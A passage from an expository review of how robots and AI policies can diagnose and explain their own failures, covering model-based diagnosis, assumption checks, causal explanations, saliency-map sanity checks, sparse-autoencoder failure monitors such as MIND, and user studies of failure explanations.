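To find diagnoses, Reiter's algorithm obtains one conflict set, tries blaming each of its members in turn and checks whether a conflict remains. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson later found that the published version could miss diagnoses, and they supplied a corrected version with a proof. The consistency check can also be a problem, because no procedure can decide consistency for every set of sentences in first-order logic, the language Reiter uses. For digital circuits, the check requires solving Boolean equations, which a program can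 always do.

Reiter contrasts his method with systems that encode experts' rules of thumb, such as "this symptom means that component in 90% of cases". He accepts that such experience is valuable, but his method diagnoses from first principles and doesn't use it. This keeps the method from wrongly diagnosing the usual cause when something unusual has happened. It can also find a combination of faults that nobody has seen before, provided the model includes the parts involved.

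### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

NASA tested model-based diagnosis on a working spacecraft in 1999. Remote Agent, software that worked out how to achieve goals sent from the ground, flew aboard Deep Space 1 between 17 and 21 May. According to *Remote Agent Experiment Validation*, NASA's report on the flight, a planner turned the spacecraft's initial state and goals into a coordinated set of high-level tasks, and an executive carried them out. A third system, Mode Identification and Recovery (also known as Livingstone), used a model of the spacecraft to diagnose faults and handled recovery. McHale wrote in the trade press that it monitored the spacecraft's health and tried to correct any problem it found.

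A *mode* is a condition that a component can be in, such as open, closed or stuck for a valve. Recovery requires knowing a faulty component's mode, since a valve stuck open calls for a different response from one stuck closed. Reiter's logic can represent modes because engineers can add sentences about how parts fail, such as "a faulty resistor is normally either open or shorted". Suppose the executive commands a valve to open and the flow reading stays at zero. The valve may be stuck closed, or the flow sensor may be broken. If the spacecraft's motion changes as it would with an open valve, a broken sensor is the better diagnosis, and the spacecraft can carry on without finding another way to do the valve's job.

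*Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) states the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's own verdict in its title. The flight is good evidence that this kind of reasoning can run as part of a real spacecraft's control software, but a few days of operation are much weaker evidence of how it would cope with faults its designers had not foreseen. NASA later tried a more powerful version of Livingstone on the Earth Observing-1 satellite, and officials called the results encouraging, according to *Artificial Intelligence May Aid Space Mission Technical Glitches*. There, the software had to find the root causes of simulated faults that people had devised in advance.

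### Subsystems that justify their outputs

Engineers can specify how a spacecraft's valve should behave, but specifying when a vision system should report a pedestrian is much harder, because that would amount to solving the vision problem by hand. In the MIT doctoral thesis *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, Gilpin (2020) instead checks whether each subsystem's output is reasonable.

Her architecture, also called Anomaly Detection through Explanations (ADE), treats a car as a hierarchy of subsystems. A *reasonableness monitor* around each subsystem tests its output against rules and commonsense knowledge and gives reasons for the verdict. For example, a rule could mark a vision system's output as unreasonable if it labelled the same object a car, a tree and a car again within a second. The subsystems share a symbolic language, so a separate component, the explanation synthesizer,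 can compare their reasons. When the reasons conflict, it resolves the conflict with a ranked list of priorities and rules about general goals such as passenger safety. It outputs an argument tree that links each conclusion to the claims supporting it. An engineer can trace a conclusion back to those claims or ask how it would have differed if a claim had been different.

This adds evidence that the three-sensor example lacked. Comparing outputs left both {camera} and {lidar, radar} as possible faults, but if the camera's output is unreasonable given its own history and the lidar's is not, there is some reason to blame the camera. A priority rule that puts passenger safety first, however, can justify braking for the reported obstacle even if nothing shows which sensor is wrong. The resulting explanation would be correct about why the car braked but would not locate the fault.

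Gilpin tested the synthesizer in simulated driving scenarios, including one based on the 2018 accident in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. She also inserted errors into existing driving data and used the method to explain incorrect labels. She reports that the simulations showed the architecture's accuracy and performance. Inserted errors are a fair test of whether the method can find the faulty subsystem, because the experimenter already knows which one it is. They are weaker evidence of how well the method would work in ordinary driving, where errors may be subtler and several subsystems may fail together.

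Someone has to write the monitors' rules, but Gilpin also tried to have a system learn them. A small robotic car drove past a set sequence of traffic cones and recorded a log. When an error recurred in the log, the learning program turned it into a new rule for the monitor. It added no rules after a normal run. Learning rules this way extends the monitor to errors its designers missed, but only after those errors have happened and left a recognisable pattern in the log.

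Gilpin's later position paper, *Accountability Layers* (2023), argues that explaining one subsystem is not enough for a machine made of many. She separates an internal explanation, which gives the reasons for one subsystem's behaviour, from a system-wide explanation, a mostly causal chain built from the internal ones. An internal explanation of the Cruise car's pullover would have stopped at the side-impact verdict, and it would have taken a longer chain to trace the error back to the misplaced track. Gilpin also wants people to be able to correct a machine's explanation when it is wrong, which they currently cannot do. The paper reports no experiments.

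### Checking a robot's assumptions

Every planning or control program relies on assumptions, such as that the floor is level or that the wheels turn at the commanded speed. Gautam, Crandall and Goodrich, who proposed comparing an agent's model with the results of its actions, also helped develop a more detailed method called assumption-alignment tracking. In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, by Cao, Gautam and colleagues, the robot's designers list the assumptions behind each of its decision-making programs and write a small program to check each assumption. Other programs, called progress checkers, measure the task's progress, for example by the robot's average speed or the share of the distance it has covered.

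The robot uses the checks to estimate when it will finish:

estimated finishing time = t + P × η.

Here t is the time already spent, P is the time the rest of the task should take if every assumption holds, and η is a correction based on past runs. To find η, the robot searches those runs for moments with similar check results. For each, it compares the time it needed from that point with the time the planner predicted.

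Suppose a robot has 300 seconds to arrange some blocks, has used 100, and should need 90 more. Three similar past moments have correction factors of 1.2, 2 and 3. Multiplying the remaining 90 seconds by each factor gives total times of 208, 280 and 370 seconds. If the three count equally, the estimated chance of finishing in time is two in three. The actual method gives closer matches more weight.

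Cao and colleagues tried this in two kinds of simulated maze and on a real robot arm that arranged nine coloured blocks. In the first kind of maze, a robot steered towards a charging pad using an overhead camera. The team ran 41 simulations in each of four layouts, two for training and two for testing, and varied the camera's noise and distortion and the wheels' speed and drift. The more violations per unit of time the checkers detected, the longer the robot took, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. The team ran the robot arm 30 times for training and 30 times for testing, and altered the camera settings in 20 runs of each set.

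In all three settings, the estimates distinguished successful from failed runs well by the halfway point. Assumption checks were useful earlier than progress checks, especially where a camera showed the whole workspace. In the other maze, the robot sensed only its immediate surroundings and had to move around before it could detect a problem.

The method's estimates were sometimes slow to change or wrong. In one run, the researchers damaged the simulated robot's wheels so badly that it drove in circles. The checkers detected the violations, but the estimated chance of success stayed too high for a long time because no training run had included such severe drift. In another run, a person kept moving each block just before the robot arm could grasp it. The checker for the assumption that the world was stationary didn't work properly, so the estimate based on assumptions alone wrongly predicted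 success. The progress checks showed within about 40 seconds that the robot was making no progress, but not why. When the designers had written no assumption check for hitting walls, the assumption-based estimate took seven steps to respond to a series of collisions.

A list of violated assumptions doesn't by itself identify the faulty part. Cao and colleagues noticed that camera noise often triggered the checks on the robot's wheels, because the robot judged its motion partly from the camera. A mechanic who took the list literally would inspect the healthy wheels as well as the camera. Reiter's method would do better here. The movement check involves both camera and wheels and gives the conflict set {camera, wheels}, while the noise check involves only the camera and gives {camera}. The only minimal diagnosis is therefore the camera.

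### Turning the checks into explanations

In *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich used the checks to produce short messages in English. Each message lists the violated assumptions and gives the current chance of success, along with what that chance would be if a particular assumption had the opposite status. The program computes the second figure by flipping one check result and rerunning the prediction.

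They tested this on a simulated robot that arranged blocks, with 47 runs for training and 19 for testing. The predictor reached an AUROC of 0.916 and an average calibration error of 8.6%. Because 12 test runs succeeded and 7 failed, the AUROC is based on only 84 pairs of a successful and a failed run, and another set of 19 runs could easily give a noticeably different value. In one run, the message listed the chance of success as about 5%, but 75% if a block had been in a position where the robot could grip it. Cao and colleagues report that a few steps later a block was in such a position and the estimate was about 75%.

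This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both figures came from the same predictor. The researchers did not intervene in the run to make the block grippable while leaving everything else unchanged. If dim light made blocks look ungrippable and also made the robot put them in the wrong place, violations would correlate with failure in the training data, but making the block grippable would do little to prevent the failure. Cao and colleagues judged the messages themselves and left user studies for later.

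### Searching for the nearest success

Researchers on causation draw a distinction that applies directly here. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, organise their review of robot explanations around Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", which has three levels:

- *Association*, written P(y | x), is how often y occurs in cases where x occurs. A predictor trained only on recorded runs supplies this.
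- *Intervention*, written P(y | do(x)), is how often y would occur if someone set x deliberately, whatever normally determines it.
- A *counterfactual* concerns a single past case. Given that the robot did x′ and the result was y′, it asks what would have happened with x instead.

Explaining why a particular run failed requires the third level, or at least a causal model that can stand in for it. In *Why Did I Fail?*, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro learned such a model from simulated runs as a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables influence which, with a probability for each influence. Simulation helps because a program can set one variable at a time and repeat the task as often as needed. When the robot fails, the method looks for the closest state in which the robot would have succeeded and gives the difference as the explanation. Marfil and colleagues report that the model transferred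 from simulation to several real robots with different bodies.

Suppose a robot drops a cup onto a shelf from 12 centimetres up and 3 centimetres off centre, and the cup falls over. The network gives this state a 10% chance of success. Centring the cup would raise the chance to only 20%, but releasing it from 4 centimetres would raise it to 90%. If no smaller change achieves as much, the explanation is that the robot released the cup too high. This explanation is useful because it also gives the correction. However, which cause the robot identifies depends partly on how its designers measure the size of a change, since lowering the release point by 8 centimetres may be easy for one arm and impossible for another under a low shelf.

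Marfil and colleagues place this work on the intervention level, although contrasting a failure with a success that didn't happen sounds like a counterfactual. Their classification is defensible because the network represents what usually happens after a given release, and leaves out what was specific to this cup on this occasion. They place only three of the nine approaches they compare on the counterfactual level.

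Krarup and colleagues developed a system that explains why it chose a plan. People tend to ask contrastive questions, such as "Why did you do A instead of B?" The system turns the question into a constraint, makes a new plan that includes B, and shows how it differs from the original. The answer might be that B would have taken twice as long. This works because the planner has an explicit list of what each action requires and changes. If the list is wrong, the comparison can be faithful to the robot's reasoning but still mislead people about what would happen in the world.

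A causal model can also lack the variable that explains a failure. Marfil and colleagues discuss a robot that hits an undetected pothole and drops the box it is carrying. An internal simulator running alongside the robot had predicted a smooth ride, so the jolt shows up as a mismatch. The robot collects possible causes from stored knowledge or a language model and replays the event in the simulator with each one, varying its size and position. It keeps the cause whose simulated sensor readings best match the real ones.

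Some of the same researchers had proposed this earlier, illustrating it with an imagined scenario rather than an experiment. The idea is attractive because the robot's model need not already include potholes. But a kerb or a loose wheel might produce much the same jolt, so a good match would make a pothole plausible without proving it was there, and the robot could go back to check.

### What the model leaves out

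All these methods produce something a person can inspect: a conflict between named parts, a chain of reasons or a violated assumption. But somebody has to supply the model, and the diagnosis can be no better than that model.

If the list of components leaves out the one that failed, every diagnosis can be wrong. Suppose all three of the car's sensors work, but the software that aligns the camera image with the other sensors uses the wrong angle, so the car looks for the obstacle in the wrong part of the image. The readings are the same as before, so the diagnoses are still {camera} and {lidar, radar}, and both are wrong. If the engineers add alignment to the list, it joins both conflict sets, and the diagnoses become {camera}, {alignment} and {lidar, radar}. The second is correct, but the car needs more evidence to rule out the other two.

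Reiter's theory can detect some bad models. A diagnosis exists only if the system description and the observations are consistent when any component may be faulty. If they contradict each other even then, the description must be wrong. This check seldom reveals that a cause is missing from the model, however, because a faulty component in a model of this kind may behave in almost any way. Assuming that some of the listed components are faulty is usually enough to make the description consistent with the observations, as it was for the misaligned camera.

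A complete set of checks also takes a lot of work to build. For the robot seeking its charging pad, Cao, Gautam and colleagues wrote about 1,100 lines of code to make it navigate and more than 2,700 to assess whether it would succeed. Even so, they did not check that the overhead camera was where the software assumed. On the robot arm, they left out camera calibration because it was too hard to check in real time. They found that a well-chosen subset of the checks, such as those on the sensors, predicted success almost as well as the full set. A subset works much less well for diagnosis, because a robot with no check on its gripper cannot identify the gripper as the problem.

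The designers must also know their programs well enough to list the assumptions, which is hard when they bought or downloaded the programs. Cao and colleagues suggest that the makers of common robotics software publish its assumptions, preferably with ready-made checkers. They also expect writing checks alongside the robot's programs to improve the programs, as writing tests does in ordinary software development, but they haven't tested this.

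A vision-language-action model poses a more basic problem because nobody can specify what each of its layers should output when working properly. Engineers therefore have nothing to compare a layer's output against. They can still check the camera that feeds the network and the motors that carry out its actions. If those work and the robot keeps knocking over a cup, the network is the most likely cause, but this diagnosis can't locate the fault within the network, which may contain billions of learned parameters.

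## Can the inside of a neural network show why it failed?

Engineers can record every number inside a trained network, but almost none of those numbers has a meaning a person could name. Some methods trace an output back to the parts of the input that influenced it, while others look for quantities in the network's internal activity that people can interpret. Both can produce convincing but wrong explanations, so testing the methods is as important as the methods themselves.

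### Saliency maps

A *saliency map* marks the parts of an input, usually the pixels of an image, that most affect a network's output. The simplest one is a gradient. If S(x) is the score that a network gives to a class such as "pedestrian" for an image x, the map is

∂S/∂x,

the rate at which the score changes with each pixel. For a network that computed only S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the map would be (w₁, w₂), the network's two weights. Gradient maps of real images tend to be noisy, and researchers devised variants that look cleaner. One of them, guided backpropagation, works out the gradient layer by layer and sets negative values to zero on the way.

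Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and recomputed the maps as they went. By the end, the network had lost everything it had learned, so any map that reflected this learning should have changed completely. The plain gradient maps did change, as did those from GradCAM, which takes the gradient at a late layer of the network instead of at the pixels. The maps from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same and closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that picks out outlines in an image and needs no training.

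In a second test, the team trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it. Some other maps were more subtly misleading, because the shape of the photographed bird stayed visible even though randomising just the top layers had scrambled the maps' positive and negative values.

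Later work qualified these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that methods which leave the gradient unmodified react to random weights, but found that the outcome also depends on how the weights are randomised. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that it depends on the images too. On pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the correct label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be useful for some tasks. The tests have since become routine. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended them to networks that locate objects, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the random-weight test to its own maps.

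Even a map that passes the test marks only a location. Suppose a robot closes its gripper short of a bowl and the map highlights the bowl. The policy may have misjudged the bowl's position or started closing the gripper too early, and the map could look the same in both cases.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A *probe* is a small model that predicts a chosen fact from a network's internal activity. If h is the list of numbers in one layer, a linear probe computes w·h + b and predicts yes when the result is positive. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Lu and colleagues in which probes of OpenVLA predicted object positions and actions with over 90% accuracy at most layers. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues)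 examines how well linear functions separate features relevant to action in several vision-language-action policies.

A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the policy uses it or that training put it there. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues probed an untrained copy of π0.5, a policy whose backbone processes images and instructions and whose action expert produces actions, in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026). In the untrained backbone, the probes reached a median AUROC of 0.87, because the camera image and the robot's joint readings enter there and remain partly readable after passing through random weights. In the untrained action expert, they fell to 0.51, about chance. After training, probes of both parts scored above 0.99.

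Probes also find only what someone decided to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* instead learns features from the network's activity without labels. It has to separate quantities mixed together by *superposition*, where a network represents more quantities than a layer has numbers, so each number mixes several.

Suppose a layer's activity consists of just two numbers and the policy tracks three facts. "Gripper about to close" pushes the activity in the direction (1, 0), "gripper near bowl" in the direction (0, 1), and "bowl grasped" in the direction (0.6, 0.8). Activity of (0.6, 0.8) could then mean either "bowl grasped" at strength 1, or "gripper about to close" at strength 0.6 together with "gripper near bowl" at strength 0.8.

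In the version that Ahmed and colleagues use, the autoencoder rebuilds the activity x as x̂ = b + Σ αᵢuᵢ. Here b is a constant, each uᵢ is the direction of one feature, and αᵢ is its strength, which cannot be negative. Training makes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ αᵢ

as small as possible. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength of the features, with λ setting the balance. Both readings of (0.6, 0.8) rebuild it perfectly, but their total strengths are 1 and 1.4, so the penalty favours "bowl grasped". That would be the wrong reading if the gripper really was near the bowl and about to close. The method assumes that few features are active at once, and someone has to check what each feature means.

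*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to vision models and sets a demanding standard for explanations. People should be able to understand an explanation, test it in controlled experiments and use it to intervene in the model.

### How MIND names features

*SAFE* and similar monitors detect failures from a policy's internal activity but output only a score. Ahmed and colleagues built MIND (Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Diagnosis) to explain failures using the same features that trigger the alarm. They tested it on three policies, π0.5, OpenVLA and LingBot-VLA.

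This kind of policy processes image patches, instruction words and parts of the coming action as separate units called *tokens*. MIND encodes each token separately, so it can distinguish a feature active on an image patch from one active where the policy prepares its next move. For OpenVLA, the autoencoder turns the 4,096 numbers for each token into 16,384 features, of which 40 to 50 are active.

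The researchers fixed a list of concepts before examining any feature. *State concepts* are facts about the scene, such as "bowl grasped". *Decision concepts* describe the action the policy is about to output, such as "gripper closing next". The simulator records when each concept is true. A feature can be named after a concept if the concept is true at least 90% of the times the feature fires, and the feature fires at least 5% of the times the concept is true. If several concepts qualify, the feature is named after the one with the highest second percentage. MIND keeps the name only if it meets the same thresholds on runs not used to choose it. For OpenVLA, these runs included new starting positions and a task that the method had never used.

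Ahmed and colleagues also ran a check similar to the 2018 tests. They trained an autoencoder on an untrained copy of OpenVLA and found no name that held up for any of the autoencoder's features, or for any individual neuron of the trained policy.

### Forcing a feature on

A feature can accompany an action without helping to cause it. To test for this, Ahmed and colleagues fixed a feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded value while the robot ran in simulation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found internal directions for how fast and which way a robot moves, and showed that adjusting them changes what the robot does.

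On OpenVLA, the test worked well for twelve of the fourteen motion concepts. The share of steps in which the arm moved in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, while other features and random directions made little difference. For the other two concepts, both downward movements, the share rose from about a third to 68% and 54%.

With π0.5, the arm moved along the named axis but in the wrong direction. When the feature named for +x movement was forced on, the share of +x steps fell from 36% to 6%, compared with 48% when random features were forced on. Ahmed and colleagues don't think the feature was misnamed, because probes trained with labels also pointed the wrong way. They attribute the inversion to how π0.5 encodes its decisions and say the name still identifies the quantity through which the policy acts.

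That defence is enough for a monitor but not for a diagnosis. A car's cooling fan runs when the engine is hot, so a running fan predicts heat, but an engineer who blamed the fan and switched it off would make the engine hotter. Similarly, the features that best predicted a movement in π0.5 were not the ones that produced it. The features that did push the arm towards +x were mostly labelled −x, and they matched that label so poorly that MIND's naming rule rejected them. Forcing one of these on raised the share of +x steps to 100%, and the robot then failed every attempt.

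### Splitting the alarm

For every named feature, MIND keeps a short history: whether the feature is on now, how much of the time it has been on over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it has been switching on and off. These numbers form a list z. A model trained on successful and failed runs gives each number a weight and adds up the results:

s = w₀ + Σ wⱼzⱼ.

MIND raises an alarm when s stays above a threshold for three frames in a row. Because s is a plain sum, its distance from the score s̄ of an average frame in a successful run splits exactly into one term per number:

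s − s̄ = Σ wⱼ(zⱼ − mean zⱼ).

A concept's contribution to the alarm is the sum of its terms. The table gives an example with three concepts and invented numbers. To keep it short, each concept has a single number, the share of recent frames in which its feature was on.

| Concept | Weight | Mean in successful runs | Now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper closing next | 3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 |
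| Gripper near bowl | −1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1 × −0.4 = 0.4 |
| Bowl grasped | −2 | 0.4 | 0 | −2 × −0.4 = 0.8 |

The contributions add up to 2.7. If an average successful frame scores −2, the current frame scores 0.7, which is above a threshold of, say, 0.5. The main reason for the alarm is that the closing feature has been on much more than usual, and the second is the absence of a grasp.

This describes exactly how the alarm computes its score, but the alarm is a separate model from the policy. If two features nearly always activate together, training can split the weight between them in different ways with almost no change in the score. To check for this, Ahmed and colleagues refitted the alarm twenty times on resampled data. An alarm's leading concept typically stayed among the top three in 90% to 95% of the refits.

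The comparison with an average frame can also mislead. At the start of any run the robot hasn't grasped the bowl yet, so "bowl grasped" would contribute 0.8 in the example even if everything was going well. MIND partly corrects for this when it writes its note afterwards, because its input includes what a successful run would have shown by that step.

### A gripper that closes too early

Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the value of internal evidence with a robot whose gripper closes short of a bowl. Video shows the miss but leaves two explanations open. If the feature for "gripper near bowl" was on, the policy apparently represented the bowl's location incorrectly, which suggests a perception fault. If that feature was off while "gripper closing next" was on, the policy was closing the gripper before it represented the bowl as within reach, which suggests a timing fault.

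In one such run with OpenVLA, the alarm sounded at step 66. According to the simulator, the failure had begun 32 steps earlier. The decision to close the gripper supplied 30% of the evidence, and a forward movement supplied 13%. No feature for a grasped bowl had activated. A language model wrote from this record that the policy had decided five times to close the gripper, but that no feature for a closed gripper had stayed active.

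The largest contribution to the alarm, 32%, came from features that are active in every ordinary frame but had become inactive. These features don't correspond to any particular concept, so that part of the alarm had no readable explanation.

A feature that never activates is also weaker evidence than the note suggests. MIND reports that the policy did not represent the corresponding concept. But a feature can be named after a concept even if it stays off in up to 95% of the cases where the concept is true, and on this group of tasks the autoencoder left about a fifth of the variation in OpenVLA's activity unexplained. The policy may have represented the grasp in a form that the named features did not capture.

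The early-closing explanation has also not been tested in the most direct way. Ahmed and colleagues forced on fourteen motion concepts in OpenVLA, but closing the gripper was not one of them. They did not suppress the closing feature in a failed run, either, to see whether the robot would then pick up the bowl. For now, the explanation is a specific, testable hypothesis that could not have come from video alone.

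### How well the alarm works

Ahmed and colleagues compared MIND with a monitor that read the policy's full activity and used the same labels. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed in brackets by the share of successful runs that set off a false alarm.

| Setting | Full activity | MIND's named features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, "Spatial" tasks | 1.00 (2%) | 1.00 (3%) |
| OpenVLA, "Object" tasks | 0.91 (7%) | 0.89 (5%) |
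| OpenVLA, "Goal" tasks | 0.92 (7%) | 0.92 (5%) |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 (4%) | 0.58 (4%) |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.63 (3%) | 0.72 (2%) |
| π0.5, simulation | 0.988 (6%) | 0.991 (3%) |
| π0.5, real robot with stove | 0.74 (13%) | 0.70 (13%) |
| π0.5, real robot with cups | 0.61 (13%) | 0.60 (0%) |

In most settings, using only readable features reduced accuracy little or not at all, even though the full activity holds far more information. On π0.5 in simulation, MIND caught 99% of the failures, compared with 95%, and typically did so 10 steps after the failure began instead of 25. The difference in AUROC was not statistically significant, and with 88 successful test runs, the difference between false-alarm rates of 3% and 6% is only two or three false alarms.

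Another limitation is that the 0.991 came from a version of the alarm built on decision trees. That version's score doesn't split into the simple sum above, so the most accurate alarm was not the one with the exact explanation.

MIND's failure detection was weak on the real robot. The robot failed 11 of 19 attempts to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, and 14 of 22 attempts to stack cups. The 95% intervals for MIND's AUROC ran from 0.44 to 0.95 on the stove task and from 0.33 to 0.86 on the cup task, so both include 0.5, the value expected from chance. The best of several alternative versions of MIND reached 0.84 on the stove task and caught 8 of the 11 failures with one false alarm. The researchers had specified all of these versions in advance, but picking the best one after seeing the results still overstates the method's performance.

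Ahmed and colleagues blame the short recordings. A person stopped the robot about two seconds after things went wrong, so only 9% to 14% of the frames in a failed run showed the failure, compared with around 65% for OpenVLA. To rule out too few runs as the cause, they cut OpenVLA's data to the same number of runs, and the median AUROC stayed between 0.86 and 1.00. But they kept the features and names learned from OpenVLA's full data, so this shows only that the alarm itself can learn from few runs.

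### How well the diagnosis works

The written notes named the right type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. On the stove task, 8 of the 11 failures could be checked against the labels, and the notes were right about 3 of them. The notes were no more accurate than a simple rule applied to the same records, which was right about 16 of the 48 and 4 of the 8. For OpenVLA, the language model's final prompt already included the rule's answer, and the model kept that answer in 41 of the 48 cases.

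Ahmed and colleagues also checked the model's answers about grasping, holding, placing and movement in the OpenVLA runs against MIND's record, and 85% to 89% agreed. This shows that the model seldom invented things, but the low scores on failure type suggest that the record often didn't contain the cause of the failure. On the stove task, the main confusion was between a lid that the robot never grasped and one that it grasped but failed to place. Features for holding the lid had fired briefly in attempts where the robot never held it.

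Ahmed and colleagues expect a richer list of concepts to help. Another option is to look for features tied to one kind of failure. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares runs that failed through "state hallucination" with clean successes and other failures, and finds features selectively associated with the hallucinations. It also reports that making the policy unlearn features reduces the hallucinations. This is closer to a causal test of a diagnosis than anything MIND attempted on a failed run, but it requires labelled examples of the failure beforehand.

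### Do the features carry over to new situations?

Swann and colleagues found that most features in robot policies are *memorised*, meaning they are tied to a few runs or one scene. A feature that responds only to one kitchen is of little use for explaining a failure in another. Other features are *general*, meaning they respond to the same sort of event across many runs. One general feature in π0.5 came on whenever the gripper was lined up above an object. Turning this feature up made the arm hover over the object and never pick it up.

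The team labelled 15 features of each kind by hand, then trained a classifier on four statistics, including the share of runs in which a feature appears and how often it switches on in each run. The classifier classified 97% of features as memorised in the π0.5 backbone trained on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and 89% in the version trained on DROID, a much more varied collection of real robot recordings. It classified over 99% as memorised in OpenVLA. Swann and colleagues trust the comparison between datasets more than the absolute numbers.

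Ahmed and colleagues reply that this result depends on how Swann's team extracted the features. Swann and colleagues averaged all the tokens of each moment into one list of numbers before training the autoencoder. Since most tokens are image patches, the average can hide information that appears in only a few tokens. Ahmed and colleagues also object that a person named each feature by looking at the runs in which it fired, and that no one tested the names on further runs.

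Swann and colleagues tried a partial separation, with one list of numbers per camera image and one per word, and found the features generally less interpretable. This weakens the first objection, though it is still plausible. The two teams also count different things. In each group of OpenVLA tasks, MIND found that at most 59 of 16,384 features had names that still fit when the tasks began from new starting positions. That is under 0.4%, about the same as the share of general features Swann and colleagues found in OpenVLA.

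Both counts may be too low, because MIND can identify only the concepts on its list, and Swann's classifier sometimes labels general features as memorised when they respond to rare events. MIND's figures are still compatible with the claim that most features are narrow, and they show that a small minority can be enough for a working alarm. Evidence for wider use is still limited, because the new OpenVLA tasks came from the same simulated benchmark as the old ones, and the π0.5 runs changed only the layout of the objects.

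In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) also encoded each token separately. They ranked features by how sharply their activity changed at key moments in the arm's movement, then silenced the top ones one at a time. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 68.0% to 48.8% on average, while silencing random features had no such effect. In π0.5's action expert, silencing almost any highly ranked feature brought the success rate close to zero. Jin and colleagues interpret this as broad sensitivity and say the meaning of individual features remains unclear. A large effect on behaviour therefore doesn't show that a feature has been labelled correctly.

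They also found that the robot almost never succeeded when they replaced the activity in layer 16 or layer 24 of OpenVLA with the autoencoder's reconstruction, even though the reconstruction captured over 99% of the variance. They explain that OpenVLA chooses each part of an action from 256 fixed values, so a slight error can change the choice, and such errors build up. Monitors like MIND, which reads layer 20 of the same policy, could therefore miss differences that are too small to register in their features but still decide whether a run succeeds.

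### Is this introspection?

MIND fits the definition of failure introspection only if "the system" includes the policy, the monitor and the language model that writes the note. The policy receives nothing back from the other two, so it can't slow down or try again because of what the monitor found. The language model, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, works from a text summary of when each named feature was on, without the camera images or the policy's activity. An engineer with the same summary would have the same information about the policy.

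In a stricter sense of the word, the policy itself would have to use information about its own states. Researchers have little opportunity to test for that in robot policies that output only movements, whereas language models can at least answer questions about their own activity.

Keeping the monitor separate from the policy helps with repairing a robot, because engineers can test or replace the monitor without retraining the policy. The drawback is that people choose the list of concepts in advance. If glare on a shiny lid causes a failure and the list has no concept for glare, MIND will attribute the alarm to whichever listed concepts changed at the same time, much as a diagnosis program attributes a fault to the listed components when the faulty one is missing from its model.

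## Do a robot's explanations of its failures help people?

Cao and colleagues left user studies of their robot's messages for future work. Ahmed and colleagues scored MIND's notes against labels, which doesn't show whether anyone could use them. The person nearest to a stopped robot is often a homeowner or a warehouse worker with no training in robotics. An explanation helps that person if it leads them to the right remedy, and experiments can measure whether it does.

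### What a novice needs to know

In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) ran such an experiment with a simulated mobile robot that had to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. The robot could fail for six reasons. The object might be missing, hidden, too far away or too close to other objects, or the robot might be lost or have a motor control error. Each cause had one remedy, which the robot could not carry out by itself.

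The team recruited 80 people online and excluded 10 who got everything right without help, since they were probably not novices. The other 70 first looked at six failures with no explanation, naming the cause of each and proposing a remedy. The team then split the participants into five groups, and each person did the same for twelve more failures. The table shows what each group learned when the object was hidden.

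| Explanation gives | Message |
|---|---|
| Nothing | None |
| Failed action | The robot could not find the object. |
| Failed action and surroundings | The robot could not find the object because something is hiding it. |
| Failed action and history | The robot finished scanning the area but could not find the object. |
| Failed action, surroundings and history | The robot finished scanning the area but could not find the object because something is hiding it. |

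Das and colleagues used the F1 score to measure how much each group improved between the two rounds. The score is high only if people recognise most cases of a fault and rarely name that fault when it is absent. Explanations that described the surroundings improved fault-finding more than explanations that left them out, and more than no explanation. They also led to better remedies than no explanation. A person can usually see that the robot has not found the carton, but may not realise that another object is blocking its view.

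Mentioning the robot's last completed action also helped, compared with no explanation, and Das and colleagues conclude that the best explanations describe both the surroundings and this history. The evidence for including the history is weaker. Each group had only 13 to 15 people, and the researchers report that explanations with both were not significantly better than those with the surroundings alone. Including both was especially useful for faults in the robot's own hardware or software, which people could not see in the pictures. For these faults, people who got both identified causes and remedies better than people who got no explanation.

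The researchers wrote these explanations by hand, but also trained a neural network to produce the fullest kind. One part of the network takes the names of the objects near the robot as input. Another combines the result with distances, speeds and the status of each action, and outputs a sentence one word at a time. The team developed the network on 60 simulated runs in the kitchen, labelled with the true causes, and tested it on 12 runs in an office with different objects. Averaged over ten trained versions, 81.81% of the explanations matched the correct sentence exactly. The network had trouble distinguishing between objects that were too far away and objects that were too close to others.

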